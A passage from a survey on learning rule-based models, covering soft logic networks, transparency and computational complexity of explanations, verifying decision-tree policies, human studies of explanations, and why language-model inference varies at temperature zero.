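Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% of errors to wrong labels, but the definition of MONK-3 suggests another cause. A robot is positive if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. If the formula's two conditions mean "octagonal body" and "blue jacket", it misses the robots with octagonal bodies, green jackets and swords. There are three body shapes, four jacket colours and three objects to hold, so these robots make up 1 in 36, or 2.8%.

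Leandro also presents a heart disease formula with 85% accuracy, found by the proximal method. This formula cannot come from the ten runs in the table, because all ten had an accuracy of 60.0%.

### Operations that survive rounding

Another approach is to choose soft operations for which rounding makes no difference. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) uses Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. The smaller of two numbers is above 0.5 exactly when both are, and the larger exactly when at least one is. Rounding the inputs and weights first therefore gives the same answer as rounding the result, however long the formula is.

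In the worked example, a Gödel "and" unit replaces each factor 1 − w(1 − x) with the larger of 1 − w and x. With weights of 0.45, each value is at least 0.55, so the unit always outputs "yes", both before and after rounding. The gap between the soft and rounded units disappears because the soft unit can no longer compute "at least two of three". If that is the correct rule, the mistakes appear during training, when the network can still learn more rules.

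Networks that take the smallest value in a group are harder to train because that value depends on only one input. Most weights therefore get no gradient at any given step, and training can stall on a poor solution. Bizzaro and Daniele add random noise to the weights' underlying parameters at each step to help training escape poor solutions.

Their system also lets a designer fix part of a formula and list options for the rest. In an artificial task of predicting wildfire risk, performance improved as the designers supplied more of the correct rule.

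The researchers compared several kinds of network on a version of tic-tac-toe in which images of handwritten digits replace the pieces. The only label for each finished board is whether X won, so the models must learn to recognise the pieces as well as the winning lines. The table shows average F1 scores over 30 runs. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

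| Model | Score before rounding | Score of the rounded formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel network with a rule-set structure | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The models perform almost equally well before rounding, but the rounded logic gate networks do no better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 0.39. Bizzaro and Daniele evaluated the formulas after naming the image network's outputs "X", "O" and "blank". This naming step probably explains the Gödel network's slight improvement, since it can remove image-recognition errors. It may also explain some of the logic gate network's fall. In four runs, the Gödel network found the exact rule set for winning, with one rule for each of the eight lines.

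Lossless rounding does not always lead to much better rules. On twelve ordinary datasets, an earlier network that multiplies truth values, as in the worked example, averaged an F1 score of 0.87 before rounding and 0.84 after. The Gödel network averaged 0.85, and it did worse than the earlier network's rounded rules on the two datasets with the most classes (18 and 26).

### Logic gate networks

A logic gate network consists of small units called gates, each with at most two inputs. The connections between gates are fixed, and training determines what each gate computes. Two yes/no inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate can output "yes" or "no" for each, which gives 16 possible operations, including "and", "or" and "exactly one". During training, each gate computes a weighted mixture of these operations, and after training it keeps only one of them.

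Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced these networks in 2022 and published a version for images in 2024. Their main advantage is efficiency, since computers can run simple gates very quickly. Bizzaro and Daniele consider them harder to read than networks of "and" and "or" units, because they nest many different operations. Researchers are still working on the discretisation gap, and a 2025 paper by Shakir Yousefi and colleagues aims to remove it.

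### Relational rules with ANDRE

Gradient descent can also learn rules with variables. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) presents a system that gives every candidate condition in a rule three probabilities: that the rule includes it, includes its negation, or leaves it out. A penalty pushes one of the three towards 1. Other penalties discourage badly formed rules, such as a definition of "X is Y's grandparent" whose conditions never mention Y.

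ANDRE combines truth values by taking a weighted average that gives the smallest values the most weight. It does not multiply them, because products shrink quickly when the inputs are uncertain. If ten conditions each have a value of 0.9, their product is only 0.35, while ANDRE's weighted average is 0.9.

Given the relations "mother" and "father", ANDRE learned the four rules needed to define "grandparent". It also solved all ten classic ILP tasks in the main comparison, as did DFORL, an earlier system that learns by gradient descent. When Sharifi and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the labels in three artificial tasks, ANDRE's average accuracy was 71%, 71% and 75%, while DFORL's was 61%, 52% and 48%. ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 correct rules in these tests.

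Sharifi and colleagues argue that search-based systems such as Popper are sensitive to noise, but the main experiments compare ANDRE only with other systems that learn by gradient descent. These experiments don't show whether ANDRE handles noise better than the versions of Popper built to handle it. ANDRE also has to convert relational data into a table of candidate conditions before training. At the end, it uses confidence thresholds to decide which conditions to keep, so borderline probabilities can still affect the final rules.

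### Direct learning or extraction?

These methods train a soft network and then derive rules from it by rounding. Whether this counts as direct learning or post-hoc extraction depends on what the developers run and score. If they discard the soft network, run the rounded rules and report the accuracy of those rules, the method is direct learning (route C), because the soft network is only a stage in learning. If they keep running the soft network and use the rounded rules to explain it, the method is post-hoc extraction (route A), and in the worked example the rules' fidelity would be only 50%.

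Whether rules belong to route B also depends on the source of the training signal. Baugh and colleagues could not train neural DNF-MT successfully on the taxi game, so they trained it to copy a conventional network that had already learned to play. Those rules belong to route B, even though the same architecture learned from rewards in the corridor game.

When a network can be read only approximately, it matters whether developers run the network or the formula they read from it. Suppose a Łukasiewicz network contains the "at least two of three" unit, and the developers describe that unit as "the first input, and either the second or the third". If they keep running the network, the formula only approximates it, even though every weight is a whole number. If they run the formula instead, they have to measure its accuracy separately, because it gives a different answer from the unit in one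 of eight cases.

A network with millions of logic gates is learned directly if its developers choose one operation for each gate, run the resulting circuit and score its answers. The circuit is then the model itself, so it can't be an inaccurate approximation of another one. But it is not a rule set, because most of its gates test the outputs of other gates instead of named properties of the input.

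Rewriting the circuit as a rule set may not help. A chain of 19 "exactly one" gates can determine whether an odd number of 20 inputs are true, but the shortest equivalent rule set has 524,288 rules, each with 20 conditions.

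## What does transparency gain?

Running rules, like running a circuit of logic gates, doesn't ensure that anyone can follow them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three properties that people often mean by transparency:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
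- A model is algorithmically transparent if people understand how the learning procedure behaves, for example because they can prove that it always reaches a unique solution.

### Five, 500 and 50,000 rules

Suppose a person needs five seconds to check one rule against a case. To be sure that no rule in a set applies, the person has to check every rule.

| Property | 5 rules | 500 rules | 50,000 rules |
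|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | yes, in 25 seconds | barely, in 42 minutes | no, it would take 69 hours |
| Decomposable | yes, if the conditions have clear meanings | yes for a rule set, hardly for a decision list | yes for a rule set, no for a decision list |
| Algorithmically transparent | depends on the learner | depends on the learner | depends on the learner |

Lipton argues that rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that nobody can simulate a very large number of rules, even if each one is simple. Some researchers limit model size for this reason. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees.

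A single decision can be much easier to follow than the whole model. A balanced tree with 50,000 leaves needs only about 16 tests to reach any of them, and Lipton suggests treating path length separately from tree size. In a rule set, a computer can point to one rule that applies, which a person can check in seconds. This works only for positive answers, because a negative answer requires every rule to fail.

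Decomposability suffers less as a model grows. Each rule in a rule set holds regardless of the others, so a doctor could find a dangerous rule among 500 without understanding the other 499. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed treatment would have endangered them. In a long decision list, a doctor couldn't check a rule on its own, because each rule depends on the ones before it.

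Algorithmic transparency depends much more on the learning algorithm than on the rules it produces. CORELS proves that its rule list is optimal for the training data, while the Decision Rules Network produces similar-looking rules without such a proof.

### Questions that a computer can answer

Even if a model is too large for a person to simulate, a program may be able to answer questions about it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard such questions are to answer for different kinds of model. The loan example can illustrate three of these questions. The applicant in case 7 has a steady income, low debt and no guarantor, and the rules predict that she will repay.

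- How few features would have to change to reverse the answer? One would be enough, such as losing the steady income.
- What is the smallest set of her features that guarantees the answer? It is "steady income and low debt", because these settle the matter with or without a guarantor.
- How many possible applicants who share a given feature get a positive answer? Of the four with a steady income, three do.

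The paper compares decision trees, perceptrons (linear models with a single threshold unit) and ReLU neural networks. The results for trees cover a slightly wider class, in which branches can rejoin after splitting.

| Question | Trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the answer | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees the answer | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
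| Whether a given set of features guarantees the answer | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Number of positive cases that share certain features | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Nobody knows a fast method for any of the other entries. Most researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

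Finding the fewest changes that would reverse an applicant's result is easier with a decision tree than with a neural network. For each leaf with the opposite answer, a program counts the conditions on the path to that leaf that the applicant fails, then takes the smallest count. A network has no comparable list of leaves, and the number of combinations of active and inactive units can double with each added unit.

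These results concern the worst case as models grow. A network with 20 yes/no features has only about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Barceló and colleagues claim only that complexity matches the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, not that it is the right definition of interpretability. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

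Barceló and colleagues did not analyse rule sets, and some questions are harder to answer about these than about trees because rules can overlap. The same overlap lets a rule set be shorter than a tree. If a rule set rejects an applicant, a program can quickly find the fewest changes that would get her accepted by looking for the rule with the fewest failed conditions. But if the rule set accepts her, reversing the answer means making every rule that applies to her fail without making another apply. Choosing the fewest features that do this is NP-hard, even if every rule has only two conditions. Counting the positive cases of a rule set is #P-complete, as it is for a network, because a program must avoid counting a case twice when more than one rule covers it.

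### Redundant conditions in trees

The obvious way to explain a tree's answer is to give the path that led to it, but the path can include conditions that make no difference. In the loan example, the tree rejects the applicant in case 5 on the path "no guarantor, steady income, high debt". If the lender gave her this path as the explanation, it would list her steady income as a reason for the refusal, but the tree rejects everyone with high debt and no guarantor, whatever their income. The path "no guarantor, steady income, low debt" also has a redundant condition, because steady income and low debt are enough for acceptance. Two of the tree's four paths are therefore longer than necessary.

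*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found the same problem in published examples. A tree in a textbook by Zhou uses two measurements to separate crosses from circles, and one of its three paths is redundant. The paper lists eleven other publications whose trees contain redundant paths. These trees were presumably chosen because they were easy to read.

A program can remove the redundancy by testing each condition in turn and dropping it if the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with the opposite answer. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) reports that this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one of the two tree learners tested, on datasets with up to 58 features. Every condition left is needed, but dropping conditions in another order might give a shorter explanation. Finding the shortest one is the NP-complete problem in the table. Redundancy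 is therefore a weakness of reading paths directly, since a short program can quickly get a better explanation from the same tree.

### Proving that a tree never loses

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the structure of decision trees to prove facts about how a system behaves. Its method, VIPER, trains a neural network to control the system, then trains a decision tree to imitate the network, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would have worse consequences. The tree then replaces the network, so this is route B. The proof would work just as well for a tree learned directly.

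One test was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and the player must stop it from hitting the bottom by moving a paddle left or right. The tree had 31 nodes, which means 15 tests and 16 leaves. Both the network and the tree got perfect scores in trial games. Bastani and colleagues then checked whether the tree could ever lose:

1. They set out to show that a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If so, the same argument applies again from that point, and the game never ends.
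2. Within each leaf, the tree always chooses the same action, so a linear formula gives the next positions of the ball and the paddle.
3. The tests in the tree are also linear comparisons, such as whether the ball is to the left of a certain point. The claim about 40 steps therefore becomes a long statement made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".
4. They gave the opposite of this statement to Z3, a program that determines whether such inequalities have a solution. A solution would be a starting position from which the tree loses.

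Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the mistake to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree. They ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

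The original network didn't lose from that starting position, so imitation probably introduced the error. But Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether the network would lose from some other position.

They also compared the two kinds of model on a fuller version of Pong. For five game situations, they calculated how much the measurements could change before the player's action changed. This took under three seconds per situation for a tree with 769 nodes. For a neural network, a specialised verification program took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

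A tree with 769 nodes is too large for a person to simulate mentally, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's large trees for this reason. Verification requires only a structure that a program can analyse, although smaller trees still help because the program has fewer cases to consider. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, and optimises trees directly instead.

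The proof also depends on knowing the exact rules of motion. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree for the fuller game never loses, because they did not have exact rules for that game. A lender has no equations for how borrowers behave, so a similar check could not prove that a rule set's predictions are right, though it could prove that the rule set never uses a certain feature.

### What people gain from reading rules

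Inductive logic programming researchers have tested whether learned rules help people perform a task. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave an invented chemistry problem to 43 cognitive science students who knew logic programming. The problem had the same structure as learning "grandparent" from facts about mothers and fathers, but it used unfamiliar names so the students could not rely on what they knew about families.

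In one group of 22 people, only one worked out the rule from examples. The other 21 then answered seven questions about new cases and scored 1.76 on average. After seeing the four rules that an ILP system had learned, they scored 5.24 on a similar test. A second group, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, scored 4.33.

The second group gives the fairer comparison, because it had no practice with the problem. It scored about 2.6 points higher than the unaided students, a large effect of a little over one standard deviation. But if the test followed the format of the team's earlier experiment, as the paper indicates, five of the seven questions had yes/no answers, and guessing on those five alone would have earned about 2.5 points. The unaided students scored less than that, so some probably left questions blank, and part of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer.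 The experiment also compared correct rules only with no explanation, so it doesn't show that rules work better than other kinds of explanation.

Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used a disguised version of noughts and crosses to keep people from using strategies they already knew. Players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. All participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then chose moves in another 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on learned rules.

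Explanations that were short and easy to apply significantly improved performance compared with learning from the examples alone. Other explanations made performance significantly worse, even though their rules described a winning strategy. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation must stay within two limits, which they call a cognitive window.

The first limit is the number of possible programs a learner would have to distinguish. With m rule templates, p predicates, at most j conditions per rule and n rules, this number is estimated as mⁿ × p^((1+j)n). With four templates, three predicates and two conditions per rule, there are 108 possibilities for one rule, 11,664 for two and about 15 billion for five. The system's programs for winning in one, two and three moves contained one, two and five rules respectively.

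The second limit is that following the rules must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in two moves met this requirement because a player can apply it by looking at the board, without imagining the opponent's replies. The player chooses a move that gives them two lines needing one more piece and leaves the opponent with none.

The first limit varies between groups of people, so researchers have to measure it before they can predict which explanations will do harm. The results still suggest that even a correct, readable rule can do harm.

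The arrangement of rules also matters. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which people wrote descriptions of what a model predicted. Those who saw an unordered rule set were three times as accurate as those who saw a decision list, and they took less time.

### Transparent models and large errors

Reading a model is supposed to help people notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

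People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although following it exactly would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The table shows how much closer people who saw a formula stayed to this price than people who did not. The effects are in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics.

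| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices scaled down to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: people estimated the price before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01, not significant |
| 4: no warning about unusual apartments | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: with a warning about unusual apartments | 403 | 0.00, not significant |

Seeing the formula made people slightly to moderately worse at correcting the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments support this explanation, since the effect disappeared when people had already thought about the apartment or received a warning about it, both of which are easy remedies to apply. People were also worst at guessing the model's predictions when they saw the eight-feature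 formula, which showed the most information.

The participants were members of the public using a linear model, and the researchers say that rule lists, decision trees or expert users might give different results. A short rule set presents fewer numbers than an eight-feature formula, so it might be less distracting. The researchers did benefit from transparency, since they used the large figure for bathrooms to predict which apartments the model would get wrong. People who have time to study a model before anyone relies on it may therefore gain more from transparency than people who see it while making a decision.

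### Do the labels do the work?

All these benefits assume that the words in a rule mean what they seem to mean. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this assumption makes logical and probabilistic models look more interpretable than they are. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but replacing its words with random strings would not change the calculations.

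Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean working out what its internal variables correspond to in the world. A researcher has to test how a neuron responds to find out whether it detects trees, and has to test a variable labelled "tree" in the same way. He adds that a label can make people think they understand a variable when they don't, whereas a network at least makes our ignorance obvious.

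The argument applies to some rule systems much more than to others. In the loan rules, "guarantor" is a column in the lender's records, and anyone can find out what it means by looking at how the lender collects the information. NeSyFOLD's "bed" stands for the activity of a kernel, which may also respond to sofas. Rules about images, sound or text usually depend on learned detectors of this kind, so their labels need separate tests.

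Invented predicates fall between the two, because their definitions can reveal what they mean. Before their main experiments, Muggleton and colleagues gave 16 computer science students family-relationship programs, some with the names "mother" and "father" and others with meaningless symbols. Most students named the relations correctly in either case. In an experiment with 78 students, however, real names made the programs easier to understand. Names help, as Wentworth says, but at least those readers who already know the concept can also learn something about a small program's meaning from its structure.

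Several commenters on the essay replied that the difference is one of degree. One wrote that a model with five unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but that nobody can interpret a model with a trillion or a quadrillion. The same commenter suggested a more modest title, saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable too. This seems right, and it fits the rule systems covered so far, where the same notation gives two readable rules for the loan data and thousands for NN2Rules' adult income network.

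Another reply was that explicit models provide useful structure from the start. Researchers would consider it major progress to discover that a neural network was using a known procedure for probabilistic reasoning on a large diagram, even if they could not yet interpret the diagram. Someone who builds the diagram directly already knows the procedure. VIPER shows that such structure can be useful even without meaningful labels. Z3 would have found the same losing position if the variables had been called A, B and C, although the researchers still needed to know which one represented the ball.

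A third commenter pointed to large programs that people can understand and use, such as the Unity game engine and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No one can simulate a game engine in their head, but a programmer can find the part that handles collisions and study it separately. These programs are good evidence that a system can be decomposable even when it is too large to be simulatable.

They are weaker evidence about learned rules, because people designed them, divided them into parts and named the parts to match. The commenter acknowledged that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, was still far from producing anything similar. A rule learner gets some of the same benefit when a designer supplies its predicates, but less as the system invents more of its own. Another participant doubted that anyone could label the billions of parts that a learned model of the whole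 world might need.

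## What does determinism gain?

Determinism, the other benefit often claimed for running rules, can mean three different things:

- Repeatable answers: the same input always gives the same output.
- Repeatable learning: the same data always give the same model.
- Stability: slightly different data give nearly the same model.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, RIPPER's finished rules always treat identical applicants the same way, but running RIPPER again on the same data can produce different rules because it splits the examples at random.

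### Why language models vary at temperature zero

Any rule set gives repeatable answers, and a small network normally does too if it runs on one computer and handles one input at a time. Language-model services are the best-known exception. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token.

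The cause is rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Computers store most of a network's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 plus 8, which rounds to 1,010.

On a server, the order of addition depends on how many requests the software processes together in a batch. When there are many, each core of the chip can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens, and the rest of the text then builds on a different token.

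A language model server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but a user can't control how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because cores finish in a random order and add their results as they arrive. The operations that language models use to produce text rarely work this way.

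*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found the same with unmodified software. Outputs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed fixed. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added results in the order they arrived.

### A repair and its cost

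Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the operations that add up numbers with versions that add them in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

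The repair made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one, 62% longer than the standard time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to 34%. Mixed traffic was harder to handle. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and total output fell by 56%.

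The slowdown from determinism has since shrunk further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable operations for both training and running a model, and its developers report minimal overhead. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast operations and fixes only the few settings that the software would otherwise choose according to the batch. On two models, a typical request took 8% to 11% longer per token than with standard settings. The repeatable modes already built into the same software were 2.4 to 5.7 times slower than Detent, although overloaded queues account for some of that gap.

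A rule set that tests yes/no features does no rounded arithmetic, so it gives the same answers under any load and on any computer without extra work. Detent's outputs match only while the model, hardware and settings stay the same, and *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable operations are not enough if the surrounding software splits the same prompt differently between runs. Networks can therefore be repeatable too, but repeatability is easier to achieve with rules and carries over to other computers. Systems such as NeSyFOLD lose part of this advantage, because a network supplies their conditions and a rounding difference could turn a borderline "bed" into "no bed".

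### Does the same data give the same rules?

An exhaustive search makes no random choices. If CORELS or Popper runs to the end with the same data and settings, it should return the same rules, as long as it breaks ties in a fixed way. For example, the two loan rules fit the data equally well in either order, so the list that CORELS returns depends on which order it keeps. A search with a time limit may also return different rules on a faster computer.

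Many other learners depend on chance. The gradient methods start from random weights, so their results can vary between runs, as neural DNF-MT's did in the corridor game. A learner that uses a language model to invent predicates, as ADVENT does, can get different suggestions each time, even at temperature zero.

In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) show that chance alone can change every rule a method returns. They used RuleFit, an existing method that selects and weights rules taken from many decision trees, to predict which items from a semiconductor production line would fail inspection. The data covered 1,567 items, with 590 measurements each. Two runs on the same data returned 14 and 30 rules. No rule appeared in both lists, although some tested the same measurements with different cut-off points.

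SIRUS, the researchers' own method, returned the same six rules both times, even though it also begins with randomly varied trees. It counts how often each possible rule occurs in the trees and keeps the rules above a chosen frequency. With enough trees, these frequencies hardly depend on chance. SIRUS also allows only a few cut-off points for each measurement, so similar rules count as the same.

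Extraction can be just as variable. *Approximation Trees* (2018) trained decision trees to imitate a single random forest on randomly generated inputs, much as TREPAN imitates a network. In 100 repetitions, almost every six-layer tree had a different structure. When the method kept generating inputs until the evidence for each test in the tree was strong enough, only a few common structures remained.

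Developers can make most of these learners repeatable by saving the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices. This works for networks too. After LMSYS fixed the seeds and changed several software settings, two separate training runs of a language model produced identical curves. With a saved seed, an auditor can reproduce a model exactly. But if another seed would have given quite different rules, the auditor still has no reason to prefer the ones in use.

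### When the data change slightly

A learner can be repeatable and still be unstable, because removing a single case can change the rules it finds. In the loan data, case 7 is the only borrower who repaid without a guarantor. CORELS finds the same two rules every time it runs on all eight cases. Without case 7, "guarantor" alone fits the remaining seven, so CORELS drops the rule about income and debt on every run.

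In real data, changes much smaller than one missing case out of eight can matter. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped to develop decision trees, observed that randomly removing 2% or 3% of the training data can produce a quite different tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that this happens when many different models are almost equally accurate. Suppose the best first test for a tree classifies 871 of 1,000 borrowers correctly and the second-best classifies 870. Removing two borrowers can make the second test the better one, and every later test may then change.

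Bénard and colleagues measured this effect on 19 public datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part each time, so any two models shared eight-ninths of their training examples. They defined stability as the share of rules that two models had in common. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Learner | Average share of rules in common | Lowest and highest dataset |
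|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 32% | 9%, 69% |
| RIPPER | 34% | 4%, 84% |
| Node harvest (rules from a random forest) | 44% | 20%, 71% |
| CART (a decision tree) | 51% | 21%, 100% |
| CBA (rules from frequent combinations of features) | 57% | 9%, 98% |
| Bayesian Rule Lists | 66% | 19%, 94% |
| SIRUS | 73% | 55%, 87% |

On average, RIPPER kept only about a third of its rules when about a ninth of its training data changed. Some of this instability comes from RIPPER's own randomness, which would alter its rules even on identical data. The same is true of RuleFit and Node harvest. The researchers also made SIRUS's competitors more stable by first sorting each numerical feature into ten bins. Without this step, cut-off points could fall anywhere, and the tree-based methods would almost never produce exactly the same rule twice.

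The measure counts two rules as different even if their cut-offs are in neighbouring bins and they give nearly the same answers, so a low score doesn't mean the predictions changed as much as the rules did. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that trees with very different structures perform equally well when the training sample is large enough, though not when it is small. A stable learner isn't necessarily accurate either. A model that always predicts the average would be stable but useless, whereas RuleFit was the most accurate of the seven learners and one of the two least stable.

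Proving that a model is optimal doesn't make it stable. Bertsimas and Digalakis say that optimal trees are more stable than those from greedy methods but still unstable, and *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) found only a slight advantage. To improve stability, Bertsimas and Digalakis measure the distance between two trees by matching their paths, and use it to choose the most stable trees from a collection. On six medical datasets, stability improved by an average of 38%, while predictive power fell by 4.6%.

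Instability affects a finished rule set only when someone retrains it. It matters more to people who read the rules to learn about the world. A doctor who sees a decision tree change after the hospital adds a few months of patient records has good reason to doubt both versions. Retraining can change a neural network too, but doctors don't read its weights as medical knowledge.

### Replaying, testing and auditing

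Repeatable answers let a lender reproduce a disputed decision. To do this, the lender needs the rules and the applicant's data as they were at the time, because the same rules can give a different answer if the applicant's recorded debt has since changed.

Determinism also makes regression tests easier to interpret. In these tests, developers rerun stored cases after changing a system to see whether any answers have changed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that such tests often assume that language models are repeatable at temperature zero. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with standard settings. The wording of 790 answers changed with the load, as did the final answer to 33 problems. A developer using these problems as a regression test could have wrongly blamed an update for those 33 changes.

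The variation can be large enough to affect comparisons between models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% when the model calculated with 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, its accuracy barely varied.

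An auditor can check that a company ran the model it claims to have run by repeating the computation exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible for language models without slower software if the operator records the setup and the batch size, which is one extra number for each pass through the network. His program, running on an ordinary processor, also reproduced every bit of a small language model's calculations on several types of NVIDIA chip. *DiFR* (2025) also describes exact checks as simple on a fixed setup, but notes that real services often mix chips and software. To repeat a rule set's computation, the auditor needs only the rules and the inputs.

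### Wrong every time

A repeatable answer is no more likely to be correct. If a lender's only rule is "if guarantor, then repaid", the lender will wrongly reject the applicant in case 7 however often she applies. On the mathematics test, the software's built-in repeatable mode scored 93.6%, while the standard settings scored between 93.7% and 94.0%, depending on load.

A fixed answer can also leave out information that a decision needs. Suppose a lender earns 100 on each loan that is repaid and loses 1,000 on each one that isn't. One group of applicants repays 95% of the time and another 80%. Repayment is the more likely outcome for both groups, but lending to the first earns an average of 45 per loan, while lending to the second loses an average of 120. The lender needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of applicants given an estimate of 80% repay.

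Rules can supply probabilities and still be deterministic. For passengers on the *Titanic*, SIRUS produced seven rules, each with two survival rates, such as 19% for men and 74% for women. It estimates a passenger's chance of survival by averaging the seven rates that apply. For a woman in first or second class who paid at least £10.50, the average is 64% or 66%, depending on whether she had parents or children aboard. But 95% of women in those classes survived, according to one of the seven rules. The estimate is the same on every run, but it is about 30 points too low. The error score that Bénard and colleagues report would not show this, because it depends only on how well a model ranks the passengers.

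## What does building a model rule by rule gain?

A deterministic system repeats its mistakes until someone corrects them. In incremental construction, the system learns from new evidence by adding or changing a few rules, while the other rules keep giving the same answers. Neural networks can be updated in a similar way through online training, which adjusts the weights after each new example or small group of examples. Any weight may change, and most weights affect the answers to many different inputs.

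Many rule learners aren't incremental in this sense. RIPPER builds its rules one at a time, but both it and CORELS have to start again when new examples arrive, and the new rules may differ from the old ones.

Developers can edit the rules they run, whether those rules came from a network or from data. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by adding one test, and Baugh and colleagues edited the rules of neural DNF-MT by hand. But if developers on route B want the rules to keep matching the network, they have to retrain the network and extract the rules again, which may not reproduce the old rules. On route C, developers can add a new case directly to the rules.

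### Hoeffding trees

Domingos and Hulten (2000), in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, wanted to help organisations that collect millions of records a day, too many to process repeatedly. Their Hoeffding tree reads each example once and doesn't store it:

1. Start with a single leaf that predicts the most common answer so far.
2. Send each new example to a leaf and update that leaf's counts, which record how often each value of each feature has occurred with each answer.
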